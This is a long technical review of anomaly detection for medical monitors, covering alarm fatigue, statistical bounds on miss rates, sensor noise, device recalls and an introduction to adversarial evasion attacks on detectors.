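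This detector would give a CGM wearer about three false flags a day, as many as the 99th-percentile threshold described earlier, and one true flag about every five weeks. At the same false alarm rate, a device that checks its sensors ten times a second would produce about 360 false flags an hour.

Requiring two flags in a row cuts a 1% false alarm rate to 0.01% only if the two errors are independent. Successive readings come from the same sensor and the same body, so false flags tend to arrive in runs, and the real reduction is smaller.

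*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes another approach, in which clinicians agree on an alert budget (the number of alerts staff can handle) before developers train the model. In its example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day, which makes 120 scores. If it flags 5% of them, staff get six alerts a day. If staff will tolerate only two, the software may flag no more than 1.7%, and the developer has to accept the recall at that threshold.

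### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

People who hear too many useless alarms respond late or not at all, a problem called alarm fatigue. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. Nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

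Many true alarms did not call for drug treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and guidelines advise against drug treatment for episodes shorter than 30 seconds. The units' monitors raised 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms that month. After setting aside one patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically, the researchers found 168 true alarms, of which 12 were for episodes lasting 30 seconds or more. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

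Drew and colleagues also describe a death that the press reported in 2010. A monitor had repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before the patient's cardiac arrest, but no one working on the unit recalled hearing it. Federal investigators attributed the death partly to alarm fatigue.

Better detection would solve only part of the problem. Staff had switched on the monitor's pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients with pacemakers, and leaving it off caused false alarms. Other alarms are too brief to act on. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen sensors, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A short delay would silence most of these. Similarly, a 40-second wait accounted for most of the Hypotension Prediction Index's apparent advantage.

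### The 2015 PhysioNet challenge and later results

In 2015 the research data service PhysioNet ran a public competition to filter out false arrhythmia alarms. It supplied 750 alarms for training and kept another 500 hidden for testing. The score penalised a silenced true alarm five times as heavily as a false alarm that got through:

score = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

TP counts the true alarms that the software kept, TN the false alarms it silenced, FP the false alarms it kept and FN the true alarms it silenced. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. *False alarm reduction in critical care* (Clifford, Kella and colleagues, 2016) reports that 38 teams submitted 215 entries. The best real-time entry scored 81.39. The 2016 review *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the winners silenced 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones. With 30 more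 seconds of data after the alarm, they silenced 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones. Whether the second result is better depends on how much harm a 30-second delay would do.

In 2019, *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* reported a higher score on the hidden test set than any earlier published method. Researchers have since moved to VTaC, a larger benchmark of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms labelled by experts. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) reported an average score of 85.08 on VTaC, compared with 80.08 for the best earlier real-time method in its comparison. The network kept 95.8% of true alarms, and 74.2% of the alarms it kept were true.

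The VTaC test set has 137 true and 345 false alarms. At those rates the network would silence about 6 true alarms and 299 false ones, or 87% of the false alarms. This is close to the 2015 trade-off, with about half the loss of true alarms, but the two benchmarks contain different alarms, so their scores are not directly comparable. The miss rate is also estimated from only six misses. If the alarms were independent, the actual rate could be as high as 8.5% at 95% confidence, about twice the observed rate.

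### The rule of three

A detector that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If it misses each anomaly with probability p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a detector that catches all of n independent anomalies has a miss rate of at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Catching all of 300 anomalies therefore shows a miss rate of at most about 1%, or a recall of at least about 99%. A single miss among the 300 would raise the bound on the miss rate to 1.6%. To show 99.9% recall, the detector must catch all of 3,000 anomalies.

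If one reading in 10,000 is anomalous, collecting 300 anomalies requires 3 million readings, or about 28 years of wearing a continuous glucose monitor. A hundred volunteers could supply that in three and a half months. Simulated faults are quicker to produce but give weaker evidence.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug side effects. If only 20 of the 300 anomalies came from children, the test can't rule out a miss rate of about 14% in children.

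Choosing the best of many thresholds weakens the evidence further. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, built software for the VTaC alarms that silences an alarm, keeps it or refers it for review. They wanted 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the silenced alarms were real. For one policy fixed in advance, 59 silenced alarms, none of them real, would be enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. But they compared 885 combinations of thresholds, and the best of them could look safe by luck. To allow for this, they divided the permitted 5% chance of error by 885, which raises the minimum from 59 to 191.

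In practice, some of the silenced alarms are real, so even more testing is needed. Syed and Yasaei estimate that all their training runs would meet the 5% limit with about 4,000 labelled alarms, but they had 1,555 for this purpose. A simpler version with 59 candidate thresholds met the limit in all three runs on the official data split. On the test set, it silenced 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of real ones. When they skipped the correction for multiple candidates and took the largest threshold whose observed error met the limit, the error on new data exceeded the limit in two thirds of runs.

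Even a valid bound on the error rate holds only for the average patient, and the rate can be higher when a signal is missing or unusable. Of the 213 alarms that the software silenced when there was no usable pulse signal, 16 (7.5%) were real, compared with 2.9% of those it silenced when the signals were complete.

### How dependence shrinks the sample

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and readings from one patient are not independent. If a detector misses one low caused by a person's unusual response to insulin, it will probably miss the next one too. A standard correction estimates how many independent trials a dataset is worth:

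effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of anomalies per patient, and ρ measures how similar the results within a patient are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The table applies the formula to a test in which the detector caught all 300 anomalies, 30 from each of ten patients.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of anomalies | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
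| 0.05 | 122 | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 44 | 6.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Real hospital data can be more lopsided than this. One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms that Drew and colleagues reviewed, because the monitor counted the small heartbeats in most of that patient's electrocardiogram leads as missing beats. The patient whose implant ended each episode accounted for 334 of the 502 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, so a detector that recognised only that patient's rhythm would have had 67% recall.

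PhysioNet reduced the problem by taking no more than three alarms of each type from any patient. A developer can also report results per patient. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that overlooking even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims.

### Can testing alone show a very low failure rate?

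Failures per hour is the natural measure for a device in continuous use. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), so the rule of three becomes T ≈ 3 / λ. If a safety monitor may fail dangerously no more than once per million hours, showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit takes 3 million failure-free device-hours, or about 340 device-years. Even this limit would allow 876 dangerous failures a year if 100,000 people wore the device all year.

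Aviation engineers were already facing this problem in the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. Ten thousand copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. Fixing bugs as they are found does not make this kind of testing practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated how the error rate fell with each fix in six experimental programs, and calculated that testers would wait between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the last bug they needed to remove.

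*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging improves reliability more and more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults cause failures less often and removing each one helps less. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only more testing can show that it did not. Similarly, retraining a neural network to correct one error can change its output for many other inputs.

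A limit of one failure per million hours is much looser than the aviation target. An artificial pancreas is also easier to test because it makes a decision only every five minutes, so 3 million hours contain 36 million decisions. If a simulator needs a tenth of a second for each, one computer could run them all in about six weeks. Butler and Finelli accept that very slow systems can, in principle, be tested faster than real time.

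Simulated hours count only if the simulator produces real hazards in realistic proportions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists two ways that faulty software can run for a long time without a recorded failure: the test generator may never produce the inputs that cause failure, or the checker may not recognise a failure when it happens. More hours of the same testing cannot rule out either problem.

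The main reply to the infeasibility argument is that assessors can also use evidence other than test results, including formal analysis of the code, the record of similar devices and the quality of the development process. Conservative Bayesian inference combines such evidence with testing and makes pessimistic assumptions wherever evidence is lacking. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this approach by calculating the worst-case probability of future failure-free operation across a collection of starting assumptions.

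A simplified example shows how much prior evidence can save. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any testing, that a monitor fails no more than once in 10 million hours. For the remaining 10%, the assessor assumes a rate just above the limit of one per million, because that is the unacceptable rate that testing is least likely to expose. After T failure-free hours, the odds that the monitor meets the limit are:

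odds = (0.9 / 0.1) × e^((10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷) × T)

Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 830,000 hours of testing instead of 3 million. An assessor who starts out only 50% sure needs about 3.3 million hours.

So the reduction in testing comes entirely from the initial 90%, and someone has to justify that number. This is harder for a learned detector than for a short list of rules. Pennello and Samuelson of the FDA write in *AI–Enabled Medical Devices and Diagnostics* that complex algorithms are more likely to have complex failure modes, which small validation studies can easily overlook. There is also no record of similar products to draw on, since no documented artificial pancreas on the market uses a learned safety monitor. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence raises the reliability an assessor can demonstrate, but not enough to meet the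 most extreme targets.

Staged release can supply some of the missing hours while limiting the harm. If 100 patients use a device for three months without a dangerous failure, the upper bound is about 14 failures per million hours. If 1,000 more patients then use it for three months, also without a dangerous failure, the bound falls to about 1.2. This works only if someone notices the failures. A patient who feels shaky, eats something and recovers may never report that the monitor missed a low. The hours also apply to only one version of the software, and they count towards a retrained model only if the developer can show that the change did not matter.

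### How published scores mislead

Some published results are weaker than their sample sizes suggest because the test was easier than real use. This commonly happens when the same patients appear in both the training and test data. The model can then learn those patients' heartbeats and perform worse on new patients.

In *SigmaMedStat*, Ramachandran (2026) trained an alarm filter on 498 of the PhysioNet recordings and checked for overlap by confirming that all 498 record numbers were different. This check could miss repeated patients, because PhysioNet allowed up to three alarms of each of five types per patient, so one patient could have as many as 15 record numbers. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues describe the official split of the VTaC dataset as "patient-level", but this can't be checked from the public release, which Syed and Yasaei point out contains no patient identifiers.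 Syed and Yasaei call their own splits "record-safe, never patient-safe".

A separate problem in time-series research is a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts a whole continuous anomaly as detected if the detector flags any single moment of it. The rule rewards guessing, though it seems reasonable because one alarm may be enough to alert a nurse. Suppose a day of 288 CGM readings contains one three-hour anomaly (36 readings), and a "detector" flags 10% of readings at random. It has a 98% chance of flagging at least one reading in the anomaly. The table shows its typical scores when it does.

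| | Ordinary scoring | Point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 10% | 100% |
| Precision | 12.5% | 59% |
| F1 score | 0.11 | 0.74 |

According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), Kim and colleagues found in 2022 that random scores beat the leading published methods on most benchmarks under point adjustment, but came last under ordinary scoring. A stricter variant of point adjustment, PA%K, counts the whole anomaly as detected only if the detector flags more than K% of it. With K at 20, the random detector in the example would meet that threshold about 2% of the time.

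Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the replacement scores on six benchmarks. A single run of a random detector seldom came close to the best real detector on any of them, but some scores could be gamed by running a random detector several times and keeping the best result. With three attempts, affiliation-F1 could be gamed on a quarter of the data series, and with 41 attempts, on 98%. Scores based on the ROC curve, such as the AUC, could be gamed on more than a quarter after about 9 to 11 attempts. PA%K and scores based on precision and recall resisted gaming on almost every benchmark. A researcher who tunes a model against the test data is also keeping the best of many attempts, so a paper should state how many versions its developers tried.

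Some benchmarks are so easy that a high score means little. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh argued in 2021 that a single line of code could solve many of the standard time-series problems, and they built the UCR Anomaly Archive, one of Lyu's six benchmarks, as a harder replacement. Medical data can allow similar shortcuts. In Ramachandran's data, 90% of the tachycardia alarms were true, while most alarms of the other four types were false. A rule that accepts every tachycardia alarm and rejects all others, without using the signals, would be right 78.3% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the neural network. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the network caught 59% of the true alarms, while the rule would catch only 35%.

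## How sensor noise and sensor faults degrade detection

An otherwise sound test can overstate how well a detector works if the test recordings are cleaner than the signal from a worn sensor. Noise is random error around the true value, while a fault is a lasting error such as drift, bias or dropout. Averaging several readings reduces noise but does not remove a steady bias, so a remedy for one may not help with the other.

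### Errors in three common sensors

An ECG picks up small voltages through electrodes on the skin. Ashhad, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG*, distinguish three kinds of noise in recordings from people who are moving. Baseline wander is a slow drift from breathing and body movement. Muscle noise is fast interference from muscle contractions. Electrode motion disturbs the contact between electrode and skin. *ARTA* (2026) notes that electrode motion is especially troublesome because it can produce spikes that resemble heartbeats.

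Engineers express the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

| SNR | Signal power compared with noise | Noise amplitude as a share of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 24 dB | 251 times | 6% |
| 12 dB | 16 times | 25% |
| 6 dB | 4 times | 50% |
| 0 dB | equal | 100% |
| −6 dB | a quarter | 200% |

At 24 dB the noise is barely visible on an ECG. At 6 dB, according to *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), random noise hides the small waves before and after the tall spike in each heartbeat, but the spike remains recognisable. Losing the small waves can matter because a missing wave before the spike is one sign of atrial fibrillation.

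Muscle noise gives an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 10 dB, according to a figure cited in *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026). The detector in that paper lost little accuracy at this level, though the test left out electrode motion. *DR-net-Mamba* (2026), a paper on removing ECG noise, uses ratios of 2.5 dB for baseline wander, 7.5 dB for muscle noise, 12.5 dB for electrode motion and 22.5 dB for white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. Together these give a ratio of about 1 dB, but baseline wander makes up 70% of the noise power and lies mostly below one cycle per second, where a filter can remove much of it. Without baseline wander, the ratio is about 6 dB.

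An optical pulse sensor, such as the one in a smartwatch or a fingertip oximeter, shines light into the skin and measures how the returning light changes with each pulse of blood. A loose sensor lets in outside light, and cold fingers weaken the pulse. Darker skin absorbs more of the light, and some oximeters overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin, which can hide a shortage. Movement can also produce a false pulse. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (Boulanger, 2026) reports that steps repeat about once or twice a second during walking. Many heart rates fall in the same range, 60 to 120 times a minute, so software can mistake steps for heartbeats.

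Makers of current CGMs typically report an average error of about 8% to 10% against a blood test, or 10 to 12 mg/dL when glucose is 120 mg/dL. This average doesn't distinguish between several kinds of error. Glucose in the fluid under the skin lags behind blood glucose, so a reading is too high while glucose is falling. With a ten-minute delay and a fall of 2 mg/dL per minute, it is 20 mg/dL too high when the wearer most needs a warning. A sensor's response can also drift over days of wear. Sleeping on the sensor squeezes the tissue around it, so the reading may drop within minutes and recover when the person rolls over. If the radio link fails, readings stop.

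### From a wrong reading to a wrong alarm

Many detectors use the rate of change, which magnifies noise. Suppose each CGM reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. The slope between two readings five minutes apart then has a standard error of:

√(10² + 10²) / 5 ≈ 2.8 mg/dL per minute

If glucose is perfectly steady, this slope will still show a fall of 2 mg/dL per minute or more in 24% of readings, or about 69 times a day. A straight line fitted to six readings is much steadier. Its standard error depends on how widely the reading times tᵢ spread around their average t̄:

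10 / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² = 10 / √437.5 ≈ 0.5 mg/dL per minute

With the same steady glucose, the fitted line would show such a fall less than twice a year, but it responds later to a real one. If glucose suddenly starts to fall at 2 mg/dL per minute, the two-reading slope shows the full rate after five minutes, apart from noise. The fitted line shows only 0.7 mg/dL per minute after ten minutes and takes 25 minutes to reach 2.

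Real CGM errors are correlated between neighbouring readings, because drift, delay and pressure all last for several readings. The table shows how this correlation changes the result, assuming it fades steadily as the time between readings increases.

| Correlation | Error of two-reading slope (mg/dL per minute) | Error of six-reading slope (mg/dL per minute) | Error of six-reading average (mg/dL) |
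|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 0.48 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.48 | 8.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 9.5 |

Strongly correlated errors largely cancel when software subtracts one reading from another, so slopes become more accurate. Averaging doesn't cancel these errors, and at a correlation of 0.95, the average of six readings is hardly better than a single reading. A developer who assumes independent errors will overestimate the noise in a short-term slope and underestimate the error in a smoothed glucose level.

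Noise also raises a learned detector's anomaly scores. The autoencoder example in the first section had four readings and a threshold of 40. If the network still returns the same smooth curve, independent errors of 10 mg/dL add about 4 × 10² = 400 to the score on average, and the detector flags 98% of normal windows. To reduce that to 1%, the developer would have to raise the threshold to about 1,330. The detector would then miss the window with the false reading of 90, which scored 975 without noise, about half the time.

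The third outcome is unstable output. If true glucose stays at 72 mg/dL and the alarm limit is 70, an independent error of 10 mg/dL puts 42% of readings below the limit. The alarm then switches on or off at about every second reading. Requiring glucose to rise to 80 before the alarm stops would reduce the switching but would also keep the alarm on longer after a real recovery.

A single error in detecting heartbeats can have a similar effect. Suppose a heart beats exactly every 0.8 seconds and the software misses one beat in a ten-second window. One of the 11 measured intervals is then 1.6 seconds, which raises the standard deviation of the intervals from zero to about 240 milliseconds. Boulanger gives a standard deviation of more than 100 milliseconds as typical of atrial fibrillation.

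### When noise raises the F1 score

A detector's F1 score can rise under noise without any improvement in detection. In the invented example below, noise pushes more of both the normal and the anomalous inputs over the threshold.

| | Clean signal | Noisy signal |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 35% |
| F1 with 100 anomalies and 100 normal inputs | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| F1 with 100 anomalies and 9,900 normal inputs | 0.16 | 0.04 |

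On the balanced test set, the detector scores higher with noise than without it, even though it raises seven times as many false alarms. A detector that flagged every input would score 0.67 on that set, which is also higher than the score without noise. With a realistic share of normal inputs, the detector scores higher without noise. Researchers testing the effect of noise therefore need to report recall and the false alarm rate separately, at a threshold fixed before they add the noise.

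### Gaussian noise and what it leaves out

Most noise tests include Gaussian noise, random errors that follow a bell curve. A single number sets its size, anyone can reproduce it, and the mathematics is simple, as in the slope calculation above. A later section describes an experiment that used it to test an artificial-pancreas monitor.

Noise tests usually add Gaussian noise, in which each error is independent of the last and equally likely to be high or low. Real errors often break both assumptions. Pressure on a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), for example, lowers many readings in a row. Errors can also depend on the patient's activity. Exercise raises the heart rate and loosens electrodes at the same time, so the signal is worst when the heart is working hardest. Gaussian noise also doesn't reproduce stuck sensors, missing data or steady bias. Nor does it represent an attack, because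 an attacker would choose the change that does the most damage.

The type of noise can matter more than its level. *DeepArrhythmia* tested a classifier on 400 short ECG segments, containing 5,374 heartbeats, with added Gaussian noise and baseline wander. Baseline wander had almost no effect, even at 6 dB. Gaussian noise made little difference down to 12 dB, but at 6 dB the classifier got worse at recognising beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, along with two rarer types. A heart monitor needs to find these abnormal beats, and a score averaged over all beats would understate the loss because most beats are normal.

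### Tests with recorded noise

For a more realistic test, researchers add recorded noise to clean, correctly labeled ECGs. The noise usually comes from the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database, which contains one half-hour recording each of baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion.

In *TrustFlow-ECG*, Kamel and Nadeem (2026) used these recordings and artificial mains hum at levels from 0 to 20 dB. Their test set had 4,000 ten-second windows from eight ECG records not used in training. A neural network first cleaned each window, and standard software then located the heartbeats. Even after cleaning, the F1 score for finding heartbeats was 0.878 and the heart rate was wrong by 6.3 beats per minute on average. Two other networks had errors of 7.9 and 9.2 beats per minute.

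Kamel and Nadeem also found that the true noise level had a correlation of only 0.46 with a combined measure of the error remaining in a window. A statement that a detector "works at 10 dB" therefore means little without the type of noise.

Some measurements need a cleaner signal than others. *Analysis of Autonomic Regulation in Cancer Survivors During Daily Physical Activity* (2026) cites a finding that measures of heart rate variability are unreliable at signal-to-noise ratios of 5 dB or below and stable only above 10 dB. Average muscle noise produces a ratio of about 10 dB, at the edge of the stable range.

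*A reproducible benchmark of QRS detection algorithms across diverse ECG datasets* (Wolf, Rahlmeier et al., 2026) compared 17 methods of finding heartbeats, using data that included real movement. Learned methods held up better than traditional signal processing in heavy noise, but their performance varied more between datasets. The learned methods had all been trained on a single dataset, and Wolf and colleagues expect more varied training data to help. The choice between learned and traditional methods therefore depends on whether the bigger problem is noise or unfamiliar equipment and patients.

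Many tests rely on the same noise database, which limits what they can prove. The database contains only 90 minutes of noise, and studies reuse it for training and testing. *DR-net-Mamba* takes its training noise from the first 15 minutes of each recording and its testing and evaluation noise from the remaining 15 minutes. The training and test noise therefore don't overlap, but they come from the same recording set-up. A new electrode, or a patient who moves differently, could produce noise unlike any in the database.

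### Filtering and its limits

A filter works well when noise and signal have different frequencies. Boulanger's filter keeps ECG frequencies between 0.5 and 40 Hz, so it removes slow drift and mains hum. It cannot remove a movement spike that has the same frequencies as a heartbeat.

Learned denoisers can do better because they recognise the shape of a heartbeat. In 2020, Reljin and colleagues used one to raise heartbeat detection from 61% to 92% on signals from an armband, according to the review *From wrist to heart*. *DCPA-SNN, Direct-Coding-Physics-Aware Spiking Neural Network* later reported an average detection rate of 96.7% under different conditions, with electrode-motion noise between −6 and 4 dB. But according to the review, most such studies measure the signal and not what happens to patients, so it is uncertain whether cleaner waveforms reduce false alerts.

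A denoiser can also produce a clean-looking signal that is wrong. Kamel and Nadeem trained a second network to predict how unreliable each restored window was. With only the restored signal as input, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the true error. The correlation was 0.75 with only the noisy original, and 0.86 with the original, the restored signal and the difference between them. Denoising had evidently removed much of the evidence that something was wrong, so a safety monitor that receives only the cleaned signal would lack that evidence.

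### Quality checks that reject disease

A signal-quality check decides whether a window is good enough to analyse. The danger is that an abnormal heartbeat can look like noise. Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment*, report a check that they built in 2022 as part of a student project. It correctly rejected 97.3% of noisy recordings in its main test. The results on a separate set of clean recordings from heart patients were less reassuring:

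| Rhythm in the clean recording | Recordings | Passed by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm | 1,826 | 91.0% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1,780 | 65.8% |
| Atrial flutter | 445 | 62.9% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm that starts above the lower chambers) | 587 | 58.8% |

Even a perfect atrial fibrillation detector would have a recall of only 65.8% on these recordings if it analyzed just those that passed this check. In another dataset, the check passed an even smaller share, 57.7%, of recordings of heartbeats driven by a pacemaker. Mao and colleagues attribute the errors to unusual waveform shapes. Fast or slow rhythms with normal shapes caused far fewer errors.

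*Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources* (Kalpande, Sahu and Lone, 2025) reports an average noise detection accuracy above 90% across four datasets, including some not used in training. The method relies on heart rate variability, which atrial fibrillation also changes. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the check rejects recordings from sick patients more often, so developers should report the pass rate for each heart rhythm.

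Boulanger notes that strict checks reduce false alarms but can also make the detector miss real arrhythmias that occur during movement. If a patient's heart rhythm becomes abnormal only on the stairs, no window containing the abnormal rhythm might ever pass the checks.

### Adding a second sensor

A second sensor can help separate a fault from a real event. *Sensor Anomaly Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks for Healthcare* (Haque, Rahman and Aziz, 2015) predicts each of several vital signs from its recent history, then takes a majority vote on whether the readings depart from their forecasts. If the heart rate departs from its forecast while pulse, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen stay normal, the heart rate sensor is probably at fault. If most of the vital signs change together, the patient is probably ill. The vote fails when an illness affects only one vital sign at first, or when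 one movement disturbs several sensors at once.

More recent systems measure the disturbance directly. Boulanger's arrhythmia detector combines the ECG with an accelerometer, which records body movement, and learns how much weight to give each. Boulanger also trained it on ECGs with noise at 24, 12 and 6 dB. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% on clean signals to 88.2% at −6 dB, which was outside its training range. Boulanger reports this as a 46% improvement over training at one noise level.

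Training with noise takes little extra work and clearly helped in this test, but the added noise was synthetic. Boulanger also used recordings of healthy people walking, running and gesturing. Because none of them had an arrhythmia, the recordings can show how many false alarms movement causes but not how many arrhythmias the system misses. Boulanger gives a false positive rate of 0.09%. If that rate applies to each heartbeat, the system would raise about 90 false flags a day for a heart that beats 100,000 times a day.

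When two sensors of the same type disagree, software needs a third reading to decide which is wrong. Identical sensors may also share a fault, so two continuous glucose monitors from the same defective production line could agree and both be wrong.

### Letting the detector abstain

A detector can also decline to give an answer when the signal is too poor. Kamel and Nadeem tested this by discarding the 20% of windows that their network rated least reliable. The F1 score for detecting heartbeats rose from 0.878 to 0.918, and the average heart rate error fell from 6.3 to 4.9 beats per minute. These figures imply an average error of about 12 beats per minute in the discarded windows, so the network tended to pick out the windows with larger errors.

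The gain was smaller on 9,675 windows from a different ECG database, where discarding the same share cut the heart rate error from 10.5 to 9.3 beats per minute. The network still ranked these windows fairly well without retraining, but the remaining error was almost twice as large as on the original data.

Abstaining improves a detector's score partly by excluding hard cases, which something else must then handle. If a heart monitor in a hospital abstains, a nurse can check the patient, but an artificial pancreas has to deliver some amount of insulin even when its monitor abstains. It can fall back on a preset basal rate, but that rate may be too high for someone whose glucose is already dropping. A fair test would therefore include the outcome of the fallback and count the true anomalies in the discarded windows. Syed and Yasaei's alarm filter shows why this matters, since real alarms were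 more common among those it silenced without a usable pulse signal.

### What reports from the field add

Mitra and colleagues cite an analysis of 266 FDA adverse-event reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to October 2021, of which 218 (82%) involved problems with data acquisition. In 203 of those, the device captured no data, mostly because of mechanical and other hardware failures. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 reports. Only 15 reports (6% of the total) described captured data that contained errors.

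The analysis shows that the hardware around a model often fails, but it provides little evidence of how often noise misleads a detector. Such errors may also go unreported, because people can overlook a reading that is wrong but plausible. Manufacturers submitted most of the reports, so the counts are not failure rates.

Faulty glucose sensors provide more direct evidence of harm. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction for about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in the United States because some could give falsely low readings. The company traced the problem to one production line and estimated that about half of the sensors had already been used or had expired. It had received 736 reports worldwide of severe adverse events "potentially associated" with the fault, 57 of them in the United States, and seven such reports of deaths, none of them there.

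The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. The agency put the recall in its most serious class. Falsely low readings over a long period can lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin. Neither notice gives the size of the reading error, so readers cannot calculate from them whether a particular detector would have detected the error.

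A steady bias is hard to detect inside an artificial pancreas because the controller compensates for it. Suppose a sensor reads 30 mg/dL too low and the controller aims for 110 mg/dL. The controller reduces insulin until the reading returns to 110, by which time true glucose is 140. A detector that uses only the sensor readings has nothing to flag, because they look normal. A finger-prick blood test would expose the error. A monitor could also check for a sudden drop in insulin delivery, though exercise or a change in diet can have the same effect. The risk applies to systems in use, since Mitra and colleagues list the Libre 3 Plus as the sensor for the Twiist insulin delivery system.

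Missing readings can mislead a controller too. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes pump software that miscalculated the glucose trend across a gap in CGM data if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at either end of the gap. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. The recall record lists only 85 pumps, but the fault shows why developers should test how software handles gaps as well as noisy readings.

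Acting on false alarms created new hazards in simulations by Zhou and colleagues, and recall data suggest that it also injures real patients. Some Tandem Mobi insulin pumps falsely detected blockages and stopped delivering insulin until the user responded (Newsroom America, 2026). By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. The recall notice does not describe the blockage detector as a learned model.

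## How small deliberate changes to the input defeat a detector

Random sensor noise moves a detector's score up or down. An attacker can instead calculate which change to the input moves the score furthest, so a change smaller than the sensor's ordinary error may defeat a detector that works well despite random noise. Making such a change while the detector is in use is called an evasion attack, and the altered input is called an adversarial example.

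### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

An attacker may want to hide an anomaly by lowering its score below the threshold, or to create a false alarm by raising the score of a normal input. In a device that acts on its alarms, a false alarm can do direct harm, as the Tandem pump recall shows.

Sources define "evasion" and "availability" attacks differently. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) uses "evasion" only for hiding an anomaly and calls a forced false alarm an "availability attack". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "evasion" for any altered input that changes a model's prediction during use, and "availability" for attacks that keep people from using the system.

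In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works inside but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the learned weights. NIST notes that white-box attacks require very strong assumptions and that researchers study them mainly to test a system against the worst case.

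The perturbation budget is the largest change that researchers allow the attacker to make. They often express it as ε, the most that any single input value may change. One study described below set ε at a tenth of the data's standard deviation. For patients whose glucose has a standard deviation of 30 to 50 mg/dL, that would be 3 to 5 mg/dL, at most half the average error of a continuous glucose monitor. The budget applies only to the test, and a real attacker could exceed it.

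### Calculating the most damaging change

A neural network learns by small corrections. The training software calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how the model's error would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. The same calculation works for the inputs. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, leaves the weights alone and moves each input value in the direction that raises the error:

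x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

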